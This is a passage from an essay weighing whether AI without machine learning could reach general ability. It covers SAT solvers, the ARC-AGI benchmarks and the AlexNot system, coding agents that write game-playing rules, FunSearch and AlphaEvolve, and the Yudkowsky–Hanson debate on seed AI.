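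A defender of symbolic AI can argue that a SAT solver is more than a one-task system. Companies use the same solvers to check chip designs, plan deliveries and find compatible versions of software. In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook proved that every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check can be translated into SAT, and that the translation is never very long. The same solver can then work on any of these problems without being rebuilt. On this view, general ability already exists, and people only have to phrase their problems correctly.

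But most of the intelligence is needed to phrase the problem. The triples were easy to translate because the question was already exact. If a hospital wants a rota for its nurses, someone has to find out which shifts need a specialist, how much rest people need and what the staff will regard as fair, then write these requirements as clauses. If that person forgets the rule about rest, the solver can return a rota in which one nurse works for 60 hours without a break. For tasks like comforting a patient or choosing a research topic, nobody knows how to write the clauses. Cook's theorem does not cover these tasks because there is no quick, exact check for success. The theorem also does not limit how long the solver will take, and the combinatorial explosion remains for many problems that are easy to state.

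People could try to write the translator by hand as well. It would have to understand ordinary descriptions of any situation and know what they leave out, and Lenat's staff spent decades trying to achieve that. Today a language model can often produce the clauses, but then the system's generality comes from the neural network, which uses the solver as a tool.

### Joining many specialists

Another idea is to collect thousands of one-task programs and add a dispatcher that sends each problem to the right one. This would be useful, and large companies already run thousands of separate programs, but many real tasks need several skills at once. A thousand programs form 499,500 pairs, and each pair that has to work together needs a common way to describe the problem. Cyc's specialised reasoners had a common way to describe problems in their shared workspace, but staff still had to interview experts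 when the system got stuck.

The collection also has no program for tasks its designers did not foresee, so it would have general ability only if it could write new one-task programs for itself. To do this, it would have to work out the rules of an unfamiliar problem from a few examples.

### The ARC tests and AlexNot

Chollet designed a test of that ability, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), in 2019. Each task gives two to six pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be "mirror the picture" or "give each shape the colour of the largest shape". Every task has a different rule, so a programmer can't write them all down in advance. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and symmetry.

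Program search without neural networks did well at first. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations on images, while no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, argues in *Beat ARC-AGI Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that such brute-force search demonstrates skill rather than intelligence. When the organisers made a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, they removed every puzzle that brute force could solve and often combined two or more rules in one task.

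AlexNot is a recent attempt to solve these harder puzzles without neural networks. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe how it looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. The idea is that a program which compresses the examples has probably captured their rule. In the standard version of this idea, the best program minimises

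$$L(\text{program}) + L(\text{errors})$$

where $L$ is a length in bits and the errors are whatever someone would have to correct in the program's output. A grid of 100 squares in ten possible colours takes about 332 bits to list square by square, so three such grids take nearly 1,000. If the instruction "mirror the picture" takes 20 bits and reproduces all three, it is by far the better description. Counting the errors as well means that a program with one wrong square can still rank highly, so the search can keep it and improve it.

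AlexNot evolves its programs by varying candidates and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the variations by looking for the kinds of things people notice. AlexNot ends up with a range of possible rules, all of which a person can read, and a rough probability for each.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, equivalent to 16 out of 120. It used 30 seconds of processor time per task, costing $0.000035. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

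| System | Neural network | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot, 2026 | No | Public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| MindsAI, third place in 2025 | Yes | Private | 12.64% | |
| NVARC, first place in 2025 | Yes | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot with NVARC, 2026 | Yes | Contest leaderboard | 31.53% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | Yes | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
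| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Yes | Semi-private | 90.4% | |

The contest scores come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Opus 4.5 result from ARC Prize, and the Opus 5 result from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The test sets are different, so small gaps between the scores mean little. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says the organisers matched the sets for difficulty, so a score on one should predict a score on another. But anyone can read the public tasks, and developers can fit their pattern-matchers to them, even unintentionally. For the same reason, the 7.5-point gap between NVARC's contest score and the combined score is only a rough measure of AlexNot's contribution.

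AlexNot's 13.33% would have been remarkable in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0%. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, which reports o3's score, also gives an average of 60% for ordinary people. That average may understate human ability, because another forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, suggests that some tasks have several reasonable answers but only one counts. The best language models now score about 90%.

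Opus 4.5 cost about 63,000 times as much per task as AlexNot, but AlexNot's cost advantage is hard to turn into a higher score. If AlexNot spent as much as Opus 4.5, it could search for three weeks of processor time instead of 30 seconds. But in a blind search with 50 possible operations at each step, 63,000 times more computing adds fewer than three steps. Good pattern-matchers would get more out of the same computing, but people have to write them. AlexNot's cost also covers only the electricity and hardware for each run, not the work of designing the system.

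A variant, AlexNot-ODE, uses the same approach to find differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. Given a few noisy measurements of a cooling cup of coffee, for instance, such a program would try to discover that the coffee cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's. Case and Danger report that the variant rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business. This is some evidence that the method can carry over to another subject, but a person had to make the variant, and a pattern-matcher for symmetrical shapes is presumably not much use for equations.

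AlexNot is "without machine learning" only in the looser sense. People built it by hand, but it fits a program to examples each time it runs, much as inductive logic programming does. Anthropic's Claude models also helped with the code and the research. Case and Danger say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They present AlexNot as a proof of concept and think its methods would work best in a hybrid system.

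### Whether language models are still one-task systems

Ten years ago, translating a text, summarising it and answering questions about it usually required three different systems. A single language model now does all three, and the range of tasks has kept growing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol both proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

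Tests of office work show similar breadth. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports on a benchmark of finance, coding, legal and tax tasks, weighted by each sector's share of the American economy. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra 63.1%. On a broader index of tests, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 53 points and Google's previous model of that class, released a little over seven months earlier, 30. These models do many kinds of work, but most of it resembles something in their training data, so the scores don't settle how they handle tasks that nobody foresaw.

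ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests that more directly. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The benchmark for each game is the second-best of ten people who played it for the first time, and the score for a level is

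$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%, so a program can't do well by trying everything.

The best models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at first, although people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models often mistook a game for another one from their training data, or finished a level without learning the rule behind their success. In an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, ARC Prize's Gregory Kamradt blamed training focused on coding, which he called "a very scoped and narrow domain". His explanation applies the one-task argument to systems that could already write software and discuss philosophy.

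Strategies that people wrote into software for one game did not help with another. Researchers built special software around Claude Opus 4.6 for a game they knew, and the combination scored 97.1%. On an unfamiliar game, The Decoder reports, the same combination scored 0%.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry its own notes from one step to the next, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The whole test cost about $26,000 to run the first way and $19,000 the second.

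Some of the early failure came from the test's setup. The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, a severe handicap in a game where players have to work out the rules as they go. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model reached 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise its older notes. That is almost five times the 7.8%, but OpenAI claims only that the settings tripled the score, so the two figures may not come from the same games. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to everyone and nobody designed them for the test.

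A better reason for doubt is that the developers of Opus 5 could have trained it on similar puzzles, because the format of ARC-AGI-3 was already public. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games belonging to the researcher Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that it stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra came out later, so the same doubt applies to it. The models' skill clearly carries over to new games of a familiar type, but less reliably to new types of game. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found this unevenness as striking as the progress, since a model that could work on open mathematical problems was failing at games that most people learn in a few minutes.

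### What Chollet, LeCun and Marcus still object to

Chollet defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. Astra now meets the efficiency part of this standard in ARC-AGI-3's games, if you count actions and ignore computing costs. But no set of small games can show that a system could learn every human skill. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Chollet's 2024 complaint that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models. At the time, such models did badly on even the first version of his test. They have since proved more capable than his remark suggested, although we can't know what researchers would have achieved with the same money and a different method.

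LeCun thinks a system needs a model of how the physical world responds to its actions, which it should learn mainly from video and experience instead of text. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The article's writer learned to drive in about 50 hours of supervised practice, but language models still can't drive a car despite being trained on a vast amount of text about it. Waymo's self-driving system can drive, after more than 200 million miles on the road and billions in simulation, but it can't write an article. The objection that AI systems can do only one task therefore still applies to some of the best learned systems, and training doesn't produce general ability by itself. This doesn't strengthen the case for hand-written AI, because LeCun wants machines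 to learn more than they do now.

Marcus's main complaint is that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data. The Witness results support him, though they come from one small private test. The way Astra plays also fits his view that reasoning benefits from explicit symbols. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. But a neural network worked out and wrote down those rules for itself, a step people had to do for Deep Blue and for every SAT solver.

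Language models have weakened the argument that general AI is far off because existing systems each do only one task. In the mid-2010s, critics could truthfully say that every impressive AI system was narrow, and many concluded that general systems were a long way off. Broad systems arrived within a few years, and they came from a method that was general from the start rather than from joining narrow systems together. Supporters of symbolic AI can fairly hope for a similar change by the mid-2030s.

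Language models, however, did show an early sign of general ability. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could translate, summarise and answer questions a little, although nobody had trained it specifically for any of these tasks. It was bad at most of them, but larger versions improved at all of them. Among systems without neural networks, AlexNot probably comes closest to showing such a sign, since it works out rules that nobody gave it and its approach also works for equations. It would be a much stronger sign if the same program got better at many unrelated tasks as it received more computing power, without needing new pattern-matchers for each subject.

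## Whether AI coding agents can write the rules that people could not

AlexNot, XCON and Cyc all depended on people to extend them. The newest argument for rule-based systems is that coding agents can now write, test and maintain the rules instead.

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Jiayi Weng (2026) argues that many hand-written rules were good enough to be useful but too expensive to maintain. A programmer adds a rule to fix one case, the rule breaks another case, the programmer adds an exception, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything. XCON's upkeep fits this description. Weng compares maintaining an expert system by hand to spinning thread before the Industrial Revolution, and coding agents to the spinning machine.

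He came to this view while maintaining EnvPool, a program that runs simulated games for AI research. He wanted a cheap way to check that the games worked properly, and running a neural network every time cost too much. So he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write players that used only rules. When he simply asked for a strategy for the game Breakout, the result was mediocre. It improved when he had Codex run a whole cycle of experiments:

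1. Try the possible actions and observe their effects.
2. Write code that locates the important objects, such as the ball.
3. Write rules for choosing actions, and play full games with them.
4. Record the scores and make videos of the failures.
5. Work out what went wrong, edit the rules and play again.
6. Simplify the code and check that it still does everything it could do before.

Weng calls this "heuristic learning". The agent records its experience in code, tests and written notes, and no network's weights change, including those of the language model inside Codex. Saved tests can reveal when a new rule breaks an old ability, which human maintainers of large rule bases often discovered too late. Weng admits that rules can still pile up until even the agent can't manage them, so the agent has to keep merging small fixes into simpler rules.

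### Breakout, from 387 points to 864

In Breakout the player moves a paddle sideways to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Codex's central rule is geometry. If the ball is at horizontal position $x$ and height $h$ above the paddle, and moves $v_x$ pixels sideways and $v_y$ pixels down per step, it will land at

$$x + v_x\,\frac{h}{v_y}$$

unless it bounces off a side wall first, which the program also calculates. A ball at position 60 and height 40 that moves 1 pixel right and 2 down per step will land at position 80 after 20 steps. The first version read the ball's position from the game console's 128 bytes of memory and scored 99. A version with simpler aiming soon reached 387.

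At that point the program returned the ball well, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks. Weng remarks that a human programmer might have kept improving the accuracy of the returns. Codex inspected the video and the last few dozen moves and found the loop. It added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim by up to 12 pixels when the score hasn't risen for a long time, and the score rose to 507.

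The program then had trouble with fast, low balls because it moved the paddle too far ahead of them. Codex made it aim only three steps ahead in these cases, which raised the score to 839. The last 25 points took more trial and error. Near the end of the game, the deliberate shift in aim pulled the paddle away from the ball. Codex made the shift fade as the ball approached and corrected for a small delay in the paddle's movement. The program then scored 864, the maximum, in each of three games.

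Codex later adapted the program to find the ball and paddle in the screen image instead of the console's memory. This version reached 864 after 14,504 steps of play, but Weng points out that it started with a strategy that Codex had already worked out.

Language models had written programs that play Atari games before. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025), a model's programs scored 353 points in Breakout and the maximum of 21 in Pong. However, the researchers supplied the position and speed of every object, outlined each program, and wrote the feedback for different levels of performance. When the model received only the rewards from short stretches of play, its Pong program never scored more than 7. Weng's agent had to do more of the work that these researchers did for their model.

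### Ant and the 57 Atari games

Ant is a simulated four-legged body with eight joints that has to walk forward. Codex began with a rhythm in which the legs swing in opposite phases, which scored 2,291 on average. Correcting the walker's heading and refining the swing brought the score to 3,162. Codex then added planning, so that before each step the program tests dozens of small changes to the rhythm in a physics simulator and makes the first move of the best plan. With planning and further tuning, the program averaged 6,005 over five runs, which Weng considers typical of deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks).

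Nearly half of the final score came after Codex added a planner that could use a model of the same simulated body. Engineers had already written that model, but a robot in a kitchen has no comparably exact model of the plates, water and pets around it.

Weng also ran the method on a standard set of 57 Atari games, without human help during the runs. Codex tried each game three times using the screen and three times using the console's memory, which makes 342 runs. He forbade it to train a neural network or read the games' source code. To compare different games, researchers use the human-normalised score

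$$\frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random play}}{\text{human score} - \text{random play}}$$

so that 0 means random play and 1 means the human baseline. The table gives the median over the games and compares Codex's programs with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Player | After about 1 million steps | After about 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's rules, using the screen | 0.32 | 0.81 |
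| Codex's rules, using memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, two versions | Clearly lower | 0.88 and 0.92 |

The rules improved faster at first, but PPO overtook them. Taking Codex's best run on each game raises its median to 1.18, but this rewards lucky runs and isn't a fair comparison with PPO's average. PPO is also a modest benchmark. DeepMind's Agent57, another learned system, beat the human baseline on all 57 games in 2020, although it needed far more play. The step count also excludes the computing that Codex used to read logs and write code.

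Results varied widely between games. The rules did relatively well on Tennis, Bowling and Skiing, while PPO was much stronger on Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner. The clearest failure was Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore rooms, collect keys and avoid traps. One run scored 400 points, less than a tenth of the usual human baseline of about 4,750. The program behind that score basically replayed a fixed route of 86 longer moves without reacting to what happened. Weng concludes that ordinary if-then rules aren't enough for such games, and that the program would need a way to search, recover from mistakes and remember what it has tried.

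### Tests by other researchers

Codex wrote Weng's experiment reports as well as the programs, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the Atari runs. Other researchers have so far tested the same method on different tasks.

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) compared programs written by coding agents with the best of three reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) at controlling simulated fluids, for example by blowing small jets of air to reduce drag on a cylinder. Each agent had the same number of simulation steps as the learned controllers. The agents' programs did better in eight of the 13 environments, equally well in two and worse in three. In the hardest simulation, of turbulent flow through a channel, the agent's program reduced drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best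 neural network.

The agents could not train networks, look at hidden information or copy the environment to try out actions in advance. The last rule would probably have excluded Weng's planner for Ant, so these results are better evidence for written rules. The programs are also short. One of them controls waves in a thin film of falling liquid with five jets, and the main part of its command to jet $j$ at time $t$ is

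$$-0.3475\;\sigma_j(t-11)\;0.95^{\,j} + 0.0264$$

where $\sigma_j$ describes the shape of the wave just upstream of the jet. The program waits 11 steps because the wave needs about that long to arrive. Codex worked out this delay without a hint from the researchers. Its language model cost an average of $11.90 per environment.

These results have limits. Garnier and colleagues selected the best program for each environment, sometimes choosing among programs written by several agents. They also thank OpenAI for its support. Simulated flow control suits the method because every attempt gets an exact score.

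In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose games that language models are less likely to know well. Tsinghua University holds an annual contest in which students write programs to play a newly invented game. Yang and colleagues collected 12 of these games and 1,920 old entries, then let seven AI models write and improve their own programs. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, finished first in six games, and no model finished first in any of the other six.

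One model, GLM-5.3, climbed from 41st to 2nd place in Dorado, a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes. It spread its heroes out because sending several to one mine produced no extra gold. Later it concentrated its upgrades on two heroes, which lifted it from 14th to 3rd. But the agents generally did worse in games with longer rules. They won five of the six games with the shortest rules and one of the six with the longest. When Yang and colleagues tripled GLM-5.3's testing budget in four games it was struggling with, its best program improved in two and stayed the same in the other two, but it still won none of the four.

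In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) made the task easier for Codex by letting it read each environment's source code. Its programs beat standard reinforcement learning in 15 of 16 tasks, which included StarCraft battles, mazes and landing a spacecraft, and Codex usually needed far less practice. In one maze with a locked door, Codex reached the target after 1,789 steps, while a strong learned system that builds its own model of the world needed 400,000. In a separate test, programs that Codex wrote without seeing any demonstrations followed simple written instructions correctly every time.

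Access to the source code explains much of this, because someone had already written down exactly how that small world works. Even so, learned controllers were better at walking and at handling objects with a simulated hand. For one running task, Codex fitted a statistical model to ten recorded runs, which is machine learning.

### Recognising images without a network

Weng's programs have only limited vision. His program for playing the shooting game Doom finds monsters and supplies by colour and by grouping neighbouring pixels. This works because the game draws them in a few recognisable colours. Photographs of cups and dogs don't follow such rules, and Weng writes that he cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet with pure code and no neural network.

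At least one programmer is trying a smaller version. The post *Phase 2 of my heuristic-learning ImageNet-10 experiment* describes using Claude Code and Codex to improve a purely symbolic vision system. ImageNet-10 has ten categories, so random guessing gets 10% right, compared with 0.1% when there are 1,000. To be convincing, the system would have to come close to the accuracy of a small neural network trained on the same pictures, and stay close as the number of categories grows.

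In the forum post *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon (2024) tried a compromise between written rules and machine learning to recognize flowers. They asked a language model how the parts of an object fit together, trained very small networks to detect parts such as petals, and combined the results. When half the pictures showed the flower, their system was right 76% of the time, while an ordinary small network reached 92%. Their system also used a large neural network to divide each picture into regions, so the result tells us little about vision by rules alone.

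These difficulties suggest that a language model is in much the same position as Polanyi's human experts. A model that accepts images can recognise a cup, but it can't look up the rule it uses, because the knowledge is spread over billions of weights. Agents make rules less work to write, which solves Weng's problem of upkeep, but they do not automatically solve the problem of knowledge that nobody can state.

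### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the need for a score

Program search is a way to find rules that neither people nor models can state in advance. The best-known examples are two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). As Garnier and colleagues describe them, a language model repeatedly changes a program's source code, a computer runs the new versions, and the system keeps the successful ones to build on.

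FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line. The task was to find the largest possible cap set among the $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points with eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. People wrote a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't put three on a line. They left blank the short function that sets the priorities. The language model wrote many versions of this function, and FunSearch kept those that led to larger sets. The largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

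AlphaEvolve can change whole programs instead of one function. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard fast method from 1969 takes 49. It also wrote a short scheduling rule that Google uses in its data centres.

In hand design, an expert writes a rule based on an idea about why it should work. In program search, nobody needs such an idea beforehand. People supply the problem, a starting program and an automatic way to score the answers, and may understand the winning rule only afterwards, if at all. Heuristic learning lies between the two, because the agent reads the failures and forms a theory about them instead of mainly selecting among many variants.

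All these methods need a score that a computer can calculate. If an agent could write a common-sense rule for ten cents, the hundred million rules that Lenat thought a typical person knows would cost $10 million, far less than people would charge. But no game score would show whether a rule about grief or kitchen accidents was right. Another language model could check the rules, but it would make many of the same mistakes, and people would take years to check them all. Agents therefore help most in domains where researchers can already measure success automatically, which are also the domains where reinforcement learning works best.

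### Who supplied the knowledge

The finished Breakout program contains no neural network, and a person can read it, but it is hard to say whether this makes it a non-learning system. The soybean experts' rules had one cut-off that came from experiment, whereas nearly every number in the falling-film controller's formula, including 0.3475, came from repeated trials in a simulator. The controller is therefore closer to a decision tree than to hand-written rules. Other parts of these programs, such as the geometry of a bouncing ball, come from general knowledge, and a human programmer could have written them.

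That general knowledge came from a trained model. Codex proposed a rhythmic gait for Ant, and turned to a short-range planner when tuning stopped helping, without Weng telling it to use either. Both are established engineering methods that were presumably in the model's training text. Training thus supplied knowledge that used to require interviews with experts, and the agent wrote it down as rules.

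An agent's performance depends on the model it uses. Garnier and colleagues gave four agents the same prompts and the same simulation budget in seven environments. Their normalised scores averaged 1.13 for Codex with GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. In Yang and colleagues' contest, two models used the same agent software, but one finished first in four games and the other in one. The choice of model would make less difference if the results came mostly from the loop of testing and editing.

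Some projects add knowledge from another trained system. *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (2026) describes a search that compares each candidate program's choices with those of a separately trained teacher network and uses the differences to improve the program. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) proposes a similar loop in which a language model drafts clinical rules and revises them using statistical evidence. Such a system might look like MYCIN to a doctor using it, but its rules would come partly from data and partly from a trained model.

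Without the model, the Breakout program will still play Breakout perfectly on a cheap processor, but it can't learn Pong. Even a modest change within the same task can make a program fail. When Garnier and colleagues used a controller for the flow around a cylinder, unchanged, on a less stable flow, it scored −0.62. After the agent had worked on it again, it scored 0.24. Moving the falling-film controller from five jets to ten took only small changes to a few numbers, but the agent still had to find them.

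The general ability is therefore in the language model, and each program it writes handles only one task. To replace the model, a symbolic system would have to write its own programs for unfamiliar tasks. Without its language model, FunSearch would have to change programs at random, as researchers in genetic programming have done for decades, and most random changes make a program worse or stop it from running. AlexNot finds new rules without a neural network, but only for small, formally described problems. So far, coding agents have shown that machine learning can produce good symbolic programs, but they have not shown that AI research can manage without machine learning.

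### Two conjectures about what comes next

If agents keep improving, they might design a symbolic system with general ability of its own. Patel raised this possibility with Sutton, and it remains a conjecture. Segerie and Gédéon, who call their case "armchair reasoning", imagine a language model that writes a more capable successor in ordinary code, after which AI would no longer need deep learning. They point out that Stockfish gained more than 700 Elo points before 2020 while its code stayed about the same length, so a hand-written program can become much better without becoming unmanageable.

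They also estimate how large a general system might be. Someone who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code per concept, the system would need 100 million lines, about as many as they attribute to Apple's macOS. Agents could plausibly write that much. But the estimate assumes that ten lines are enough for a concept, and so far no number of lines has been enough for the concept of a cup. Stockfish, too, has since switched to a neural network for scoring positions.

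The other conjecture is that researchers could translate a trained network into a readable program. A network can always be written out as a long list of multiplications and additions, but the hard part is finding a much shorter program that does the same thing and that people can follow. A program of 100 million lines would have one line for every thousand weights in a network with 100 billion weights, and nobody knows whether a network can be shortened that much without losing much of its ability. Segerie and Gédéon cite a study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. This shows that people can learn some of a network's concepts, but the grandmasters still had to recognise for themselves when a concept applied, and nobody turned the concepts into a program as strong as AlphaZero.

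Either project could produce a superintelligence that contains no neural network when it runs, but both would depend on machine learning to produce the very capable system they start from. The translation would need a learned system that already had the abilities to be copied, though the readable copy might be safer, faster or cheaper to run.

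## Whether a breakthrough without machine learning could come within years

A supporter of symbolic AI can accept this whole record and still hope for success by the mid-2030s, because the field may lack only one or two ideas. If intelligence depends mainly on the right design, a small group could find that design, run it on ordinary computers and surprise everyone else. Outsiders could learn little from slow progress beforehand about how close the discovery was.

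### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who now campaigns against building superintelligence, once planned to build one himself. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) told a mailing list that symbolic AI and neural networks were both "flat wrong". He argued that thought would not appear by itself from either, so people would have to work hard to program it by hand.

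In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed that programmers write a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a person but could improve its own design, then use its greater intelligence to improve the design again. He named Lenat's Eurisko as the best existing example. He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he feared someone would develop destructive nanotechnology first.

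At that point he did not think a few simple principles would be enough. He expected the work to be too large for any single project, so he hoped to recruit volunteer programmers and start a whole industry. He soon lowered his estimate of the work. In May 2000 he announced in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived", and he later added a note to the plan saying that a better understanding of seed AI might let one private team do the job. He still expected a complicated design. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he described a mind as a large system of specialised processes that depend on one another. He was counting on a theory good enough to make such a system manageable for a small group.

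No seed AI had appeared by 2010. One missed target is weak evidence about whether intelligence needs a missing insight, but it shows that a person can feel sure of having found the insight and be wrong.

### The debate with Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on Hanson's blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected that an AI might improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far more intelligent than anything else. Hanson expected many groups to improve AI together, each adding pieces that the others could use.

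Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better tools, including better computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If a few key insights were enough to pull far ahead of everyone else, this team should have done so, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights that a large community of builders and users accumulates.

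Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's team failed to take over, while human brains succeeded, largely because of how quickly each improvement helped produce the next. The mouse made Engelbart's programmers a little faster but did not make them more intelligent.

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, a LessWrong member went through about 700 pages of the debate and related texts and scored the predictions that later events could test.

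| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Cyc work? | Almost no chance | Promising | Language models surpassed it without using its knowledge |
| Which comes first, AI or copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
| Can AI developers easily share improvements? | No, because designs differ too much | Yes, once designs converge | Most developers now use similar networks and share methods |
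| What matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Progress after 2012 relied on a huge growth in computing |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson did a little better overall. The scoring involves a lot of judgement, and several readers disagreed with it. One pointed out that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, which fits Yudkowsky's doubts about sharing.

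The last row matters most for the missing-insight view. Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human. Nobody has come close to doing that. A defender can say that researchers still haven't found the right algorithm, and no evidence rules this out. But anyone who relied on his estimate would have been very surprised by the following decade, when the largest gains came from running fairly old methods on much bigger computers.

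Neither Hanson's record nor Yudkowsky's supports the case for a breakthrough without machine learning. Hanson did worst on Cyc, the one large project in the debate that did not use learning, and by 2011 he conceded that Cyc might have too little knowledge or the wrong kind. Yudkowsky believed that AI was still missing insights, but he did not expect them to come from traditional symbolic AI. He wrote in November 2008 that the systems people usually call GOFAI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

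Some later accounts of his views are harder to rely on because they are other people's memories. A participant in an online discussion recalled that around 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic approaches were more likely than deep learning to lead to general AI. This is hard to reconcile with his remark about the moon unless he distinguished symbolic AI in general from GOFAI. Another participant recalled that in 2008 he had no favourite method but had ruled out projects like Cyc.

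### From the perceptron to language models

The history of neural networks is the best evidence of how quickly a new approach to AI can mature, because no other approach has gone from a first demonstration to broadly capable systems.

| Step | Year | Years since the perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Rosenblatt presents the perceptron | 1958 | 0 |
| Paul Werbos describes backpropagation in his thesis | 1974 | 16 |
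| Backpropagation becomes widely known | 1986 | 28 |
| AlexNet wins the ImageNet competition | 2012 | 54 |
| Google researchers publish the transformer | 2017 | 59 |
| ChatGPT brings language models to the public | 2022 | 64 |

The first delay came from a missing idea. A simple perceptron can compute the logical "and", but not "exclusive or", which should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and let the perceptron's unit switch on when its total is above a threshold $\theta$. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, switch on when either is 1, and stay off when both are 1, so

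$$0 \le \theta, \quad w_1 > \theta, \quad w_2 > \theta, \quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

A second layer of units solves the problem. One unit can detect whether at least one input is on, another can detect whether both are on, and a third can switch on when the first unit is on and the second is off. However, nobody had a good way to train the units in the middle, because the training data gives the right answer only for the final output. Backpropagation provides a way to train them by working backward from the error at the output, layer by layer, to find how a small change in each weight would affect that error.

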